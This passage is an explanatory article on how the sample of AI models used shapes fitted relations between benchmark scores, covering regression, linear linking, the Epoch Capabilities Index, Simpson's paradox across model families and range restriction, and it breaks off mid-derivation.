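# How the choice of models affects the fitted relation between two AI evaluations

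## Paired scores, fitted mappings and samples of models

Developers and outside researchers measure what an AI model can do by running it on evaluations. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as standardised tests for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, some of them expensive to run, and nobody runs every model on all of them. Researchers often try to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another instead.

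In a scatter plot of paired scores, each model is one point, with its score on evaluation X on the horizontal axis and its score on evaluation Y on the vertical axis. A curve fitted through the points is a score mapping, a function that turns a model's score on one evaluation into an expected or equivalent score on the other. The model sample is the set of models whose paired scores are used in the fit. Predictions of this general kind can be quite accurate. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 recent models and found that five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

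### Correlation

A correlation coefficient summarises such a plot in one number between −1 and 1. Three are in common use:

- Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line.
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the models' ranks, so it measures whether higher scores on X generally go with higher scores on Y, whatever the shape of the curve.
- Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both evaluations put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders (ignoring ties).

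Individual models affect Pearson's r more than they affect the other two coefficients. *MedGUIDE* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of clinical decisions, warns that r is sensitive to outliers, and *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes that a model's effect on r depends on the size of its scores. In practice, the three coefficients often agree. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared benchmark scores with human judgements of the same models and found that the choice of coefficient mattered relatively little.

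In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and computed Spearman's ρ for every pair of benchmarks. Benchmarks of one capability, such as reasoning, often correlated as strongly with benchmarks of another capability as with each other. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often correlated only weakly with each other.

Converting scores on one benchmark into scores on another requires a fitted function, because a correlation doesn't determine which scores correspond. Two benchmarks can have a correlation of 0.95 while a score of 80 on one corresponds to a score of 30 on the other. There are several ways to obtain such a function.

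### Regression and linear linking

Regression gives the best guess of Y for a model with a known X. With a straight line, the formula is

reg(x) = mean_Y + r · (sd_Y / sd_X) · (x − mean_X)

where the means and standard deviations (sd, the typical spread around the mean) come from the model sample and r is Pearson's correlation. This line makes the average squared error in Y as small as a straight line can.

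Suppose that the models in a sample average 50 on X with a standard deviation of 10, and 40 on Y with a standard deviation of 20, and that r is 0.8. A model scoring 70 on X is two standard deviations above average. Regression predicts that it will be 1.6 standard deviations above average on Y, which is a score of 72. The predicted Y score is fewer standard deviations above average than the X score because part of a very high score on X usually reflects something specific to X, including luck.

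The same thing happens when predicting X from Y, so the two regressions are different lines. Starting from 72 on Y, the regression of X on Y predicts 62.8, well below the original 70. A regression of Y on X therefore can't be used in reverse to predict X from Y.

Linear linking drops the correlation from the formula:

e(x) = mean_Y + (sd_Y / sd_X) · (x − mean_X)

A model two standard deviations above average on X now gets the Y score two standard deviations above average. In the example, an X score of 70 converts to a Y score of 80, and 80 converts back to exactly 70. This mapping is therefore a linking function, a symmetric mapping that matches the two score distributions instead of predicting one score from the other. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the preference for it to 1922, when psychologists working on intelligence tests recommended it over regression for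 making scores from different tests comparable. A more flexible version, equipercentile linking, pairs scores that have the same percentile rank, so the mapping can be curved.

The two formulas agree only when the correlation is 1. Otherwise, regression is the better choice for filling in a missing score, since linking would overshoot for strong models and undershoot for weak ones. There is a better case for linking when the goal is to find which score on a new test is as demanding as a 70 on the old one. Both formulas depend on which models are on the plot, because they use the means, standard deviations and correlation of those models' scores. Moses cautions that links between tests of different things also depend on the group that took the tests.

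### One scale for many benchmarks

A third approach fits many benchmarks at once. It supposes that each model has a single underlying ability and that every benchmark score reflects it. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who borrowed the idea from item response theory, the branch of educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The formula is

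score(m, b) = logistic(a_b · (C_m − D_b)), with logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a_b is a slope. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises with ability near that point.

Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table. The fit finds all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by making the gaps between predicted and actual scores small. Two benchmarks can share few models or none, because a chain of models tested on several benchmarks can connect them. The scale is arbitrary (adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction), so the fit needs fixed points. The version in Epoch AI's *Methodology*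 uses two older models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That version uses the same formula with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single estimate. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

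| Model's ability (ECI) | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Reading across a row gives a mapping between the two benchmarks. In general, one can solve the formula for C using the score on X and put the result into the formula for Y:

y = logistic( (a_Y / a_X) · logit(x) + a_Y · (D_X − D_Y) )

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) undoes the logistic function. The ability C has dropped out, and nothing else in the equation refers to a model. A WeirdML score of 59% therefore corresponds to an ARC-AGI score of 72% for every model, whoever built it and however they trained it. Each benchmark has one curve, and all models share it.

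A common-scale model assumes that the mapping is the same in every group of AI models, a property testing specialists call population invariance. It is not evidence for that property unless someone also examines its errors. Suppose ARC-AGI is unusually hard for one family of models, given their scores on other evaluations. The formula has no parameter for this, so the mismatch ends up partly in the errors and partly in the estimates, since the fitted difficulty of ARC-AGI will be closer to its difficulty for whichever models supply most of its scores.

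Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula still accounts for 81% of the variation on average, though some of the remaining variation is associated with which developer made the model. The assumption is much harder to defend when human test-takers are included. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with Human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. The post tries four abilities per test-taker instead of one.

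### Kinds of model

The models plotted differ in how their developers made them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually pre-train a base model on a very large body of data, then fine-tune it on additional data to make it more useful in general or to adapt it to a task. A fine-tuned specialist is a model adapted to one domain, in the report's example by further training on radiological images. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, so each answer takes more computing power.

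Models also differ in who has access to their weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private and lets others use the model only through an online interface. Only open weights let outsiders freely make and publish their own fine-tuned versions, so open-weight models tend to have many more public derivatives.

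A model family is a set of models that share a developer and lineage, or that were fine-tuned from the same base model. Researchers draw the boundaries differently. Ho and colleagues needed families with a common training recipe, so they treated Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 as three separate families. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses ancestry to predict performance, treats 143 models descended from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B as one family. Some of these are merged models, which average the weights of several parents. Distillation also blurs family boundaries, because a "student" model trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" can resemble another developer's model without sharing any of its weights.

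### How models get into the sample

The standard error formulas that come with most statistical software treat the points as independent draws from some population. Models aren't independent, partly because they descend from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that members of a family resemble each other in their recorded traits more than unrelated models do. Twenty points from fine-tuned versions of one base model may therefore carry little more information than two or three. To account for this, Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, estimated the uncertainty in their correlations by resampling whole families at a time, a procedure known as a cluster bootstrap. This widens the margin of error where relatives have similar scores, but it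 does not correct for families that are missing from the sample.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took about half of their scores from the models' own developers and warn that such scores may run higher than independent ones. Epoch AI acknowledges on its index's website that developers may cherry-pick results. It tries to reduce the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which include results whether or not they are favorable. Testing conditions also vary, and a change in the software that runs the test can shift a score by more than 5 points.

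Overlap also limits the sample, because a model appears on a scatter plot only if somebody has run it on both evaluations. Before filtering, the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. If those scores were spread at random, an average pair of benchmarks would have about one model in common. In practice, scores are concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks, so some pairs share dozens of models and many share none. They cut the table to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which raised the filled share to 23.3%. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used a smaller version with 33.8% of the cells filled, and still concluded that the benchmarks had too few models in common to estimate its correlations well.

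Ho and colleagues ran into the same shortage when they compared benchmarks with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a set success rate. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models in common with the time-horizon data. Scores on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, accounted for 97% of the variation in time horizons, but across only about ten models. The researchers suspected, probably correctly, that the fit was so close because there were so few models.

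Researchers also filter the models themselves. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark because these would distort the estimates. Relaxing the first rule left the estimated abilities much the same but produced more outliers. According to Epoch AI, the current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that fail or ace nearly every benchmark. Epoch also prioritises the most capable models, and in the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* its staff described the coverage of smaller ones as spottier. A mapping fitted to such data describes prominent, widely tested, general-purpose models, and may not hold for a small model specialised in medicine.

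The choice of models matters because real scores scatter around the fitted line. If every model lay exactly on one line, any two models with different scores would determine it. In the example with X and Y, adding models that do just as well on X but worse on Y would lower the average on Y, and the Y score matched to a 70 on X would probably fall too. Some of this movement is chance, which more data would reduce. Some may reflect lasting differences between kinds of model, which more data of the same sort would only hide. It is therefore worth asking of any fitted mapping whether the curve would move if a researcher swapped some of the models for others.

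## How pooling model families can change or reverse a slope

A line fitted to models from several families mixes the relation between scores on X and Y within each family with the relation between the families' average scores. These relations can differ in strength or direction. For example, models that score higher on X may score lower on Y within each family, even though families with higher averages on X have higher averages on Y. The fitted line depends on how many models each family contributes.

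*To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) illustrates this with the everyday example of typing. A person makes more typos when typing faster than usual, but people who type fast on average tend to be more practised and make fewer. A line fitted to hundreds of typing sessions by dozens of people would have a slope between the within-person slope and the slope across people's averages, and the fitted slope would change with the number of sessions from each person.

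### Splitting the pooled slope

For straight-line regression, the mixture has an exact formula. A model's distance from the overall mean on X has two parts: its distance from its family's mean, and the distance of that family's mean from the overall mean. The same goes for Y. Multiplying each model's X distance by its Y distance and averaging over all models gives the covariance, a measure of how the two scores vary together. When one multiplies out the parts, the cross terms cancel, because the distances from a family's own mean add up to zero. This leaves

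cov_total = cov_within + cov_between

The same steps with X in both places split the variance of X:

var_total = var_within + var_between

A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of X, so

pooled slope = (var_within / var_total) · within-family slope + (var_between / var_total) · between-family slope

The pooled slope comes from fitting one line to all the models, ignoring family. It is a weighted average of the within-family and between-family slopes. The within-family slope is cov_within / var_within. The between-family slope is the slope of a line fitted through the family means, with each family weighted by its number of models. The weights in the average are the shares of X's variation that lie within and between families. They add up to 1, so the pooled slope always falls between the other two slopes. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) derives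 this identity for epidemiology, where the groups are populations of people.

The within-family slope is a weighted average of the slopes in the separate families. Each family's weight is its number of models times the variance of their X scores, so one large family with widely spread X scores can largely determine the average. Subtracting each family's mean score on each evaluation from its models' scores, then fitting one line to all the models, gives this slope. Adding an indicator variable for each family to the regression, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for all other models, gives the same result.

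### A worked example

Suppose two model families have three models each. Within each family, every 10 extra points on X go with 5 fewer points on Y.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Pooled line's prediction of Y | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 60 | 54.3 | +5.7 |
| A2 | 50 | 55 | 59.6 | −4.6 |
| A3 | 60 | 50 | 64.9 | −14.9 |
| B1 | 70 | 85 | 70.1 | +14.9 |
| B2 | 80 | 80 | 75.4 | +4.6 |
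| B3 | 90 | 75 | 80.7 | −5.7 |

The within-family slope is −0.5. The family means are (50, 55) and (80, 80), so the between-family slope is 25/30, or 0.83. The squared distances on X add up to 400 within families and 1,350 between them, which makes the shares 22.9% and 77.1%. The identity then gives

0.229 · (−0.5) + 0.771 · 0.833 = 0.53

The pooled line rises although scores fall within both families. It predicts a score of about 65 for model A3, whose true score is 50, and it ranks the three models of family A in reverse order. Yet the pooled correlation is 0.69, which would look reasonably strong in a paper.

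Linear linking is worse here because it can't show a reversal at all. Its slope is the ratio of two standard deviations, which can't be negative. The linking slope is 0.77 for all six models and 0.5 for family A alone, where the true slope is −0.5. Anyone who links two evaluations therefore also needs to check the correlation within each family.

### Changing the number of models per family

Now suppose we add models to family B that follow the same pattern as the existing ones, so its mean and spread stay the same.

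| Models from A | Models from B | Share of X's variation between families | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 15 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 30 | 53% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 60 | 38% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90 | 30% | −0.10 |

The pooled slope falls from clearly positive to slightly negative across the rows, although the relation within each family stays the same. The pooled slope turns negative when the share between families drops below 37.5%. Samples this lopsided are realistic for open-weight models, since a popular base model can have well over a hundred public derivatives.

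In small samples, the pooled slope also depends on which individual models are included. With all of family B but only one model from family A, the slope is 0.36 if that model is A1 and 0.70 if it is A3.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the within-family and between-family slopes. If those two slopes are equal, adding or dropping models from the same family changes the pooled slope only by chance. The further apart they are, the more the pooled slope depends on which models are in the sample.

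Keeping one model per family might seem a sensible way to avoid counting relatives as independent evidence. It does solve that problem, but the resulting line estimates the relation between families. In the example, using the middle model of each family gives a slope of 0.83, even further from −0.5 than the pooled slope. Webster's rule for this is

between slope − within slope = (pooled slope − within slope) · var_total / var_between

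The multiplier is 1.3 in the example, but it can be much larger when the groups have similar averages on X. One of Webster's illustrations relates exposure to disease in two groups of people. The slope is 0.2 inside each group, 0.28 in the pooled data and 2.2 through the group averages. The group averages on X are only 0.2 apart, while individual values are either 0 or 1, and the multiplier is 25. The slope of 2.2 can't be a difference between two risks, because such a difference can't exceed 1.

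Another common remedy is a multilevel model, which gives each group its own intercept and assumes that the intercepts vary randomly around a common value. Hamaker and Grasman simulated 100 groups of 20 observations with a within-group slope of 0.3 and a between-group slope of 1. By the identity, an ordinary pooled regression on these data should give a slope of about 0.65. The multilevel model gave between 0.32 and 0.49, depending on the amount of noise at each level, so it reduced the mixing of the two slopes but did not remove it. Subtracting the group means before fitting the model brought the estimate to 0.30.

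One can also keep both relations by using two predictors, the family's mean on X and the model's distance from that mean. In the example, this correctly predicts a score of 50 for A3: 55 for the family's average, minus 5 because A3 is 10 points above its family's mean on X. However, the between-family slope is then fitted to only two points, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. Adding many more models from the same two families would not make that slope more trustworthy.

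### Reversal and weakening

Simpson's paradox, in the strict sense, occurs when a relation has one sign in every group and the opposite sign when the groups are pooled. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) note in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that researchers often call the version for continuous scores Robinson's paradox. The example with three models per family meets the strict definition, but the version with 90 models from family B does not, because its pooled slope of −0.10 is weaker than the slope in each family but has the same sign.

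Usage varies, and looser definitions take in more cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) lists three:

- Association reversal covers strict reversals and also cases in which a relation present in every group vanishes in the pooled data.
- In Yule's association paradox, no group shows any relation but the pooled data do.
- The amalgamation paradox covers every case in which the pooled relation is stronger, or weaker, than the relation in each of the groups.

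In *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) likewise attribute reversed, weakened and strengthened associations to one mechanism.

When mapping scores from one evaluation to another, a slope that pooling only weakens can do nearly as much harm as one it reverses. Suppose family A scores (40, 40), (50, 50) and (60, 60), and family B scores (70, 40), (80, 50) and (90, 60). Each family has a slope of 1, but family B needs 30 more points on X to reach the same score on Y. Both families average 50 on Y, so the between-family slope is 0, and the pooled slope is 0.23. The pooled line predicts a Y score of 49 for the model that scored 60 on both evaluations, an error of 11 points. The largest error in the reversed case was 15. Kievit and colleagues are right that a change of sign matters more for decisions such as whether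 to approve a drug, where a wrong sign means doing harm, but someone converting scores mostly cares about the size of the error.

Pooling can reverse a slope only if the families differ in their average scores on X. If those averages are equal, the between-family share is zero and the pooled slope equals the within-family slope, even when one family scores far higher on Y. Different slopes across families aren't enough. If one family's slope is positive and another's is negative, the pooled slope will differ in sign from at least one of them, but that isn't Simpson's paradox.

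It is hard to say how often reversals happen in practice. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables, with two groups and two yes-or-no variables, showed a full reversal. That figure is a poor guide to benchmark scores because model families, unlike random tables, often differ systematically in their averages, and a reversal requires a difference in averages.

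### When to separate the groups

Finding a reversal does not settle which slope to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a medical example from Simpson's 1951 paper in which 50% of patients recover whether or not they are treated. Among men, though, 61% recover with treatment and 57% without, and among women, 44% recover with treatment and 40% without. Women recover less often than men and make up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group. Treatment can't change a patient's sex, so the comparisons within each sex are the better guide to the treatment's effect.

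Separating the groups can also be the wrong choice. Birth control pills can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which promotes clots. Comparing pregnant women only with pregnant women would remove part of the pill's effect. The general rule, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised as the back-door criterion, is to adjust for common causes of the two variables but not for anything that the supposed cause changes. Two causal structures can produce identical data, so deciding whether to separate the groups requires knowledge from outside the data.

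With AI evaluations, the first step is to decide whether the question is causal or predictive. Often it is predictive. If only the X score is known for a new model from the same mix, the pooled regression line is still the best straight line for predicting its score on the other evaluation, even when the slope within every family has the opposite sign. Someone who also knows the model's family can do better with that family's own line. In the first example, the pooled line's typical error is about 10 points, while the families' own lines have no error.

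Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so differences in model size can make scores on different benchmarks rise together. A developer who wants to know whether training for mathematics will also improve story comprehension should therefore compare models of similar size. Even then, the comparison is only suggestive, because models of equal size differ in other ways. A developer deciding whether to build a bigger model should not hold size fixed, because that would remove the improvement they want to measure.

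Release date calls for similar care because it is a proxy for better data, better training methods and everything else that has changed over time. General progress raises scores on nearly all benchmarks, so two that test unrelated skills can still correlate strongly across several years of models. To find out whether they test the same skill, one should compare models from the same period. But a forecaster who wants to know what models will score on Y by the time they reach 90 on X should probably pool models from all the years, since the forecast is about general progress.

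Separating models by base model isolates the differences that arise after pretraining. This suits someone choosing between two fine-tuned versions of one base model, but not someone choosing between base models.

### MATH and MuSR on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that the correlation between two benchmarks changed sign depending on which models were included. They analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, Hugging Face's ranking of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. These include MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a set of questions about long stories that take several steps of reasoning to answer. Spearman's ρ between MATH and MuSR is about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard, but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188 models.

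The subset contains all the models with public scores on the benchmarks' subtasks, and it over-represents well-known models. Sha and Zhao also calculated partial correlations, which measure the relation that remains between two scores after removing what each shares with a third variable. Their third variable was model size, measured in billions of parameters (weights).

| Sample | Models | Correlation of MATH and MuSR | After controlling for size |
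|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leaderboard | 4,576 | about +0.5 | +0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |
| Curated subset | 188 | −0.635 | −0.625 |
| Subset, 14–35 billion parameters | 111 | −0.682 | |
| Subset, over 35 billion parameters | 50 | −0.298 | |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the negative sign. The 95% confidence interval for the subset runs from −0.714 to −0.540. That interval is calculated as if the models were independent, but even if the 188 models provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, it would run from roughly −0.84 to −0.27. The result of −0.298 for the largest models is much less certain, because an ordinary interval only just excludes zero even when all 50 models are treated as independent.

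Sha and Zhao call the change of sign "a Simpson's paradox driven by model size", but their own numbers don't support this label. If it were correct, across the full leaderboard, the correlation should be negative within each group of similarly sized models. Instead, the leaderboard correlation stays positive after controlling for size, and it is positive in all seven subpopulations they checked, which include size bands and the Qwen and Llama families. In the curated subset, the correlation is negative before and after controlling for size, and in both size bands they report.

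Controlling for model size lowers the positive correlation on the full leaderboard from about 0.5 to 0.32, so size accounts for some of it. But size explains little of the difference between the samples, because controlling for it narrows the gap only from about 1.14 to 0.95. Sha and Zhao write that differences in the mix of model sizes largely explain the reversal. They also acknowledge that selection or training style may play a role within the subset, and this second explanation fits the evidence better.

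The data don't show why MATH and MuSR scores are negatively correlated among the 188 models. Developers may have traded one skill for the other, the correlation may come from differences between a few base models, or people may have picked models with high overall scores, which can by itself turn a positive correlation negative. Splitting the subset by base model would be a useful test. Sha and Zhao advise readers to expect MATH and MuSR to move in opposite directions when choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Until someone finds the cause, that advice seems too strong, because the relation is positive among similar-sized models on the full leaderboard. Sha and Zhao do recommend checking the pattern on one's own set of models.

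All 15 pairs of the six benchmarks correlate positively on the full leaderboard, but 6 correlate significantly negatively in the subset. Controlling for model size strengthens some of these negative correlations. The correlation between MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, goes from −0.34 to −0.58, and the one between MuSR and IFEval, a test of following instructions, goes from −0.31 to −0.61. Size differences were partly hiding the negative relation in these two pairs. The correlation between MATH and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, nearly disappears, going from −0.21 to −0.02.

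### The effect on composite scores

A negative correlation limits any average of the two benchmarks. Put both scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r be their Pearson correlation. Their sum has variance 2 + 2r, and its covariance with each benchmark is 1 + r. Its correlation with each one is therefore

(1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r) / 2)

Giving one benchmark more weight raises the composite's correlation with that benchmark and lowers it with the other, so equal weights make the smaller of the two correlations as large as possible. Sha and Zhao prove this. In the subset, where r = −0.64, no positively weighted composite of MATH and MuSR can correlate above 0.42 with both benchmarks. In the full population, where r = 0.5, the limit is 0.87. A leaderboard average could therefore be a fair summary of both skills across all models but a poor one for the well-known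 models that most people compare.

The figures are slightly approximate because the theorem is for Pearson's r, and Sha and Zhao apply it to Spearman's ρ. The theorem would hold exactly for a composite that averaged the models' ranks.

### A stable pair

The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, is much more stable than the correlation between MATH and MuSR. It is 0.96 overall, and across the seven subpopulations it ranges from 0.88 for models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 for the Qwen family. The choice among these groups makes little difference for ranking models.

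A stable correlation is weaker evidence about how scores on one evaluation map to scores on the other, because two families can each have a correlation of 0.97 and still lie on different lines. The high overall correlation does limit how far apart the lines can be. A correlation of 0.96 leaves about 8% of the variance in Y unexplained, so lasting differences between families can account for no more than that, and their typical size is at most 0.28 standard deviations (roughly, since these are rank correlations). If scores on Y had a standard deviation of 15 points, typical offsets could be up to about 4 points, which is small across the whole leaderboard but enough to reorder models with close scores.

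The correlation may also change if researchers score the models differently. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 among one family's models on pooled scores but 0.556 on that family's own composite.

Even BBH and MMLU-Pro are not fully interchangeable for individual models. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard's average, the new ranking agreed closely with the old one (Kendall's τ = 0.946), but 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places, and the top model fell to fourth.

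## How the range, number and selection of models alter the relation

A fitted relation can change with the sample of models even if model families do not differ. Correlations fall when the models have similar scores, and can turn negative when the sample includes only models with high total scores. With few models, correlations also vary a great deal by chance.

### Range restriction

Suppose each model's score on Y is a straight-line function of its score on X plus random scatter, and the scatter is equally large everywhere. X then predicts a share r² of the variance in Y, and the scatter makes up the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only models from a narrower range of X, and let u be the standard deviation of X among them divided by its standard deviation among all models. The predicted part of the variance shrinks by a factor of u² while the scatter stays the same, so the new correlation is

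r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

Psychologists call this fall in the correlation "range restriction". *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives an equivalent formula for employment tests, where researchers can observe job performance only among applicants who were hired.

If r is 0.9 and u is one third, r′ is 0.57. Keeping only the top 2% of models on X has this effect when scores are normally distributed. The table assumes that X and Y have equal standard deviations across all models.

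| Models kept | u | Correlation | Regression slope (Y on X) | Linking slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Top half on X | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Top 10% on X | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Top 2% on X | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 1.59 |

Dropping models according to their X scores doesn't change the regression slope, because it doesn't change the average Y score of models with a given X score. Weak agreement between the two evaluations among the top models therefore doesn't prove that those models follow a different relation between X and Y.

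It is easy to mistake a lower correlation within a narrow range for a weaker relation. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85 overall, but little or none among patients in the middle range of body mass index. The study concluded that measuring the waist was particularly important for those patients. Bland and Altman took data from another population, with a correlation of 0.82, and divided it into four ranges of body mass index. The correlation was lower in every range than in the whole sample, as the formula predicts, although the fitted line would be the same in each range apart from random variation.

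It is more sensible to compare the fitted lines than the correlations, but a narrow range makes this difficult. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.9, so that models scatter around the line by about 6.5 points. The standard error of the slope is about 0.1 with twenty models from the full range, but about 0.3 with twenty from the top 2%. An estimated slope anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5 would then be unsurprising for the top models, even if the true slope were still 0.9.

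Narrowing the range of models affects linear linking more directly. Its slope is the regression slope divided by the correlation, so it rises from 1.00 to 1.59. Two researchers who link the same evaluations will get different conversions, even with unlimited data, if one uses all the models and the other uses only the best.

A mapping fitted to "leading models" also depends on which score was used to select them. Keeping the top 2% on Y instead of X would cut the slope of Y on X from 0.90 to 0.36, while the slope of X on Y would stay the same.

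### When the slope does change

Solving the formula for r gives an estimate of the correlation in the full range from the correlation in the narrow one. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, state that this correction requires the regression to be a straight line with equal scatter everywhere and the selection to depend on X alone. Benchmark data often violate both conditions.

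Percentage scores flatten near 0 and 100, so the relation is usually curved. On the fitted ECI curves for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, each extra point on WeirdML goes with about 2.5 extra points on ARC-AGI between abilities of 145 and 150. Between 160 and 170, where ARC-AGI scores are approaching 100%, each extra WeirdML point goes with only about 0.3. A straight line fitted to the strongest models would therefore be much flatter than one fitted to mid-range models, even though all the models lie on the same curve.

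Researchers also tend to choose models for their reputation or release date instead of their X scores. When they do, random error in X flattens the regression slope more in a sample with a narrow range of true scores. Suppose the models' true scores on X have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the error has a standard deviation of 2. Error makes up about 2% of the variance in X. Among well-known models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3, error makes up 31%, and the slope is about 30% lower than in the full sample.

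Hunter and colleagues estimate that earlier studies understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%, because they corrected for selection on X when the selection had been indirect.

### Agreement among neighbours and across years

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured how agreement between benchmarks depends on the models compared. They used more than 40 benchmarks with results up to January 2024, so the models are old, but the statistical effects should be much the same today. They calculated Kendall's τ between benchmarks for random sets of models and for sets of models with adjacent ranks, such as third to seventh. Agreement was lower for the adjacent models, and the gap grew as the sets got smaller.

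They also compared the LMSys Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, with BBH, AlpacaEval and the knowledge test MMLU. They made each comparison on the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models in the Arena. The agreement changed enough with the cut-off to support different conclusions about whether two benchmarks agree. More generally, they found that benchmarks often agreed well across a wide range of models but poorly on the few at the top.

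Average τ was just under 0.5 among the bottom models, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top, so agreement did not fall steadily as models improved. Scores were most spread out among the bottom models, which is consistent with range restriction. Perlitz and colleagues suggest that unreliable benchmarks could be another cause. If a benchmark can't reliably separate its top three models, other benchmarks can't be expected to reproduce their order. Adding questions would help with unreliability, but it would not make the models' abilities less similar.

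The same formula works when the range gets wider. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 among models of similar ability would correlate at 0.87 in a sample with three times the spread, if the line and the scatter around it stayed the same.

This matters for the correlations Epoch AI publishes between benchmarks in its database. Across 15 benchmarks, the median Spearman correlation between pairs is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Each pair has at least five models in common, which is a low minimum.

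Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Its time-horizon data, from the research organisation METR, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any benchmark would put in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from another benchmark's. The median of 0.73 is good evidence of a common trend across several years of models, but much weaker evidence of how well one benchmark would predict another's ranking of this year's leading models.

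### Selection on a total score

Selecting models on the sum of their two scores can reverse a correlation, which range restriction weakens but can't reverse. Among models with the same total, each extra point on X means one point less on Y, so the two scores have a perfect negative correlation. Among models with similar totals, some of that trade-off remains.

The size of the effect is easy to derive for jointly normal scores with equal variances, which we can set to 1. The sum X + Y then has variance 2(1 + r), the difference X − Y has variance 2(1 − r), and the two are independent. Selecting on the sum leaves the difference alone. If k is the fraction of the sum's variance that remains, its new variance is 2k(1 + r). The covariance of X and Y is a quarter of the variance of the sum minus a quarter of the variance of the difference, and the variance of each score is a quarter of the two added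 together. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

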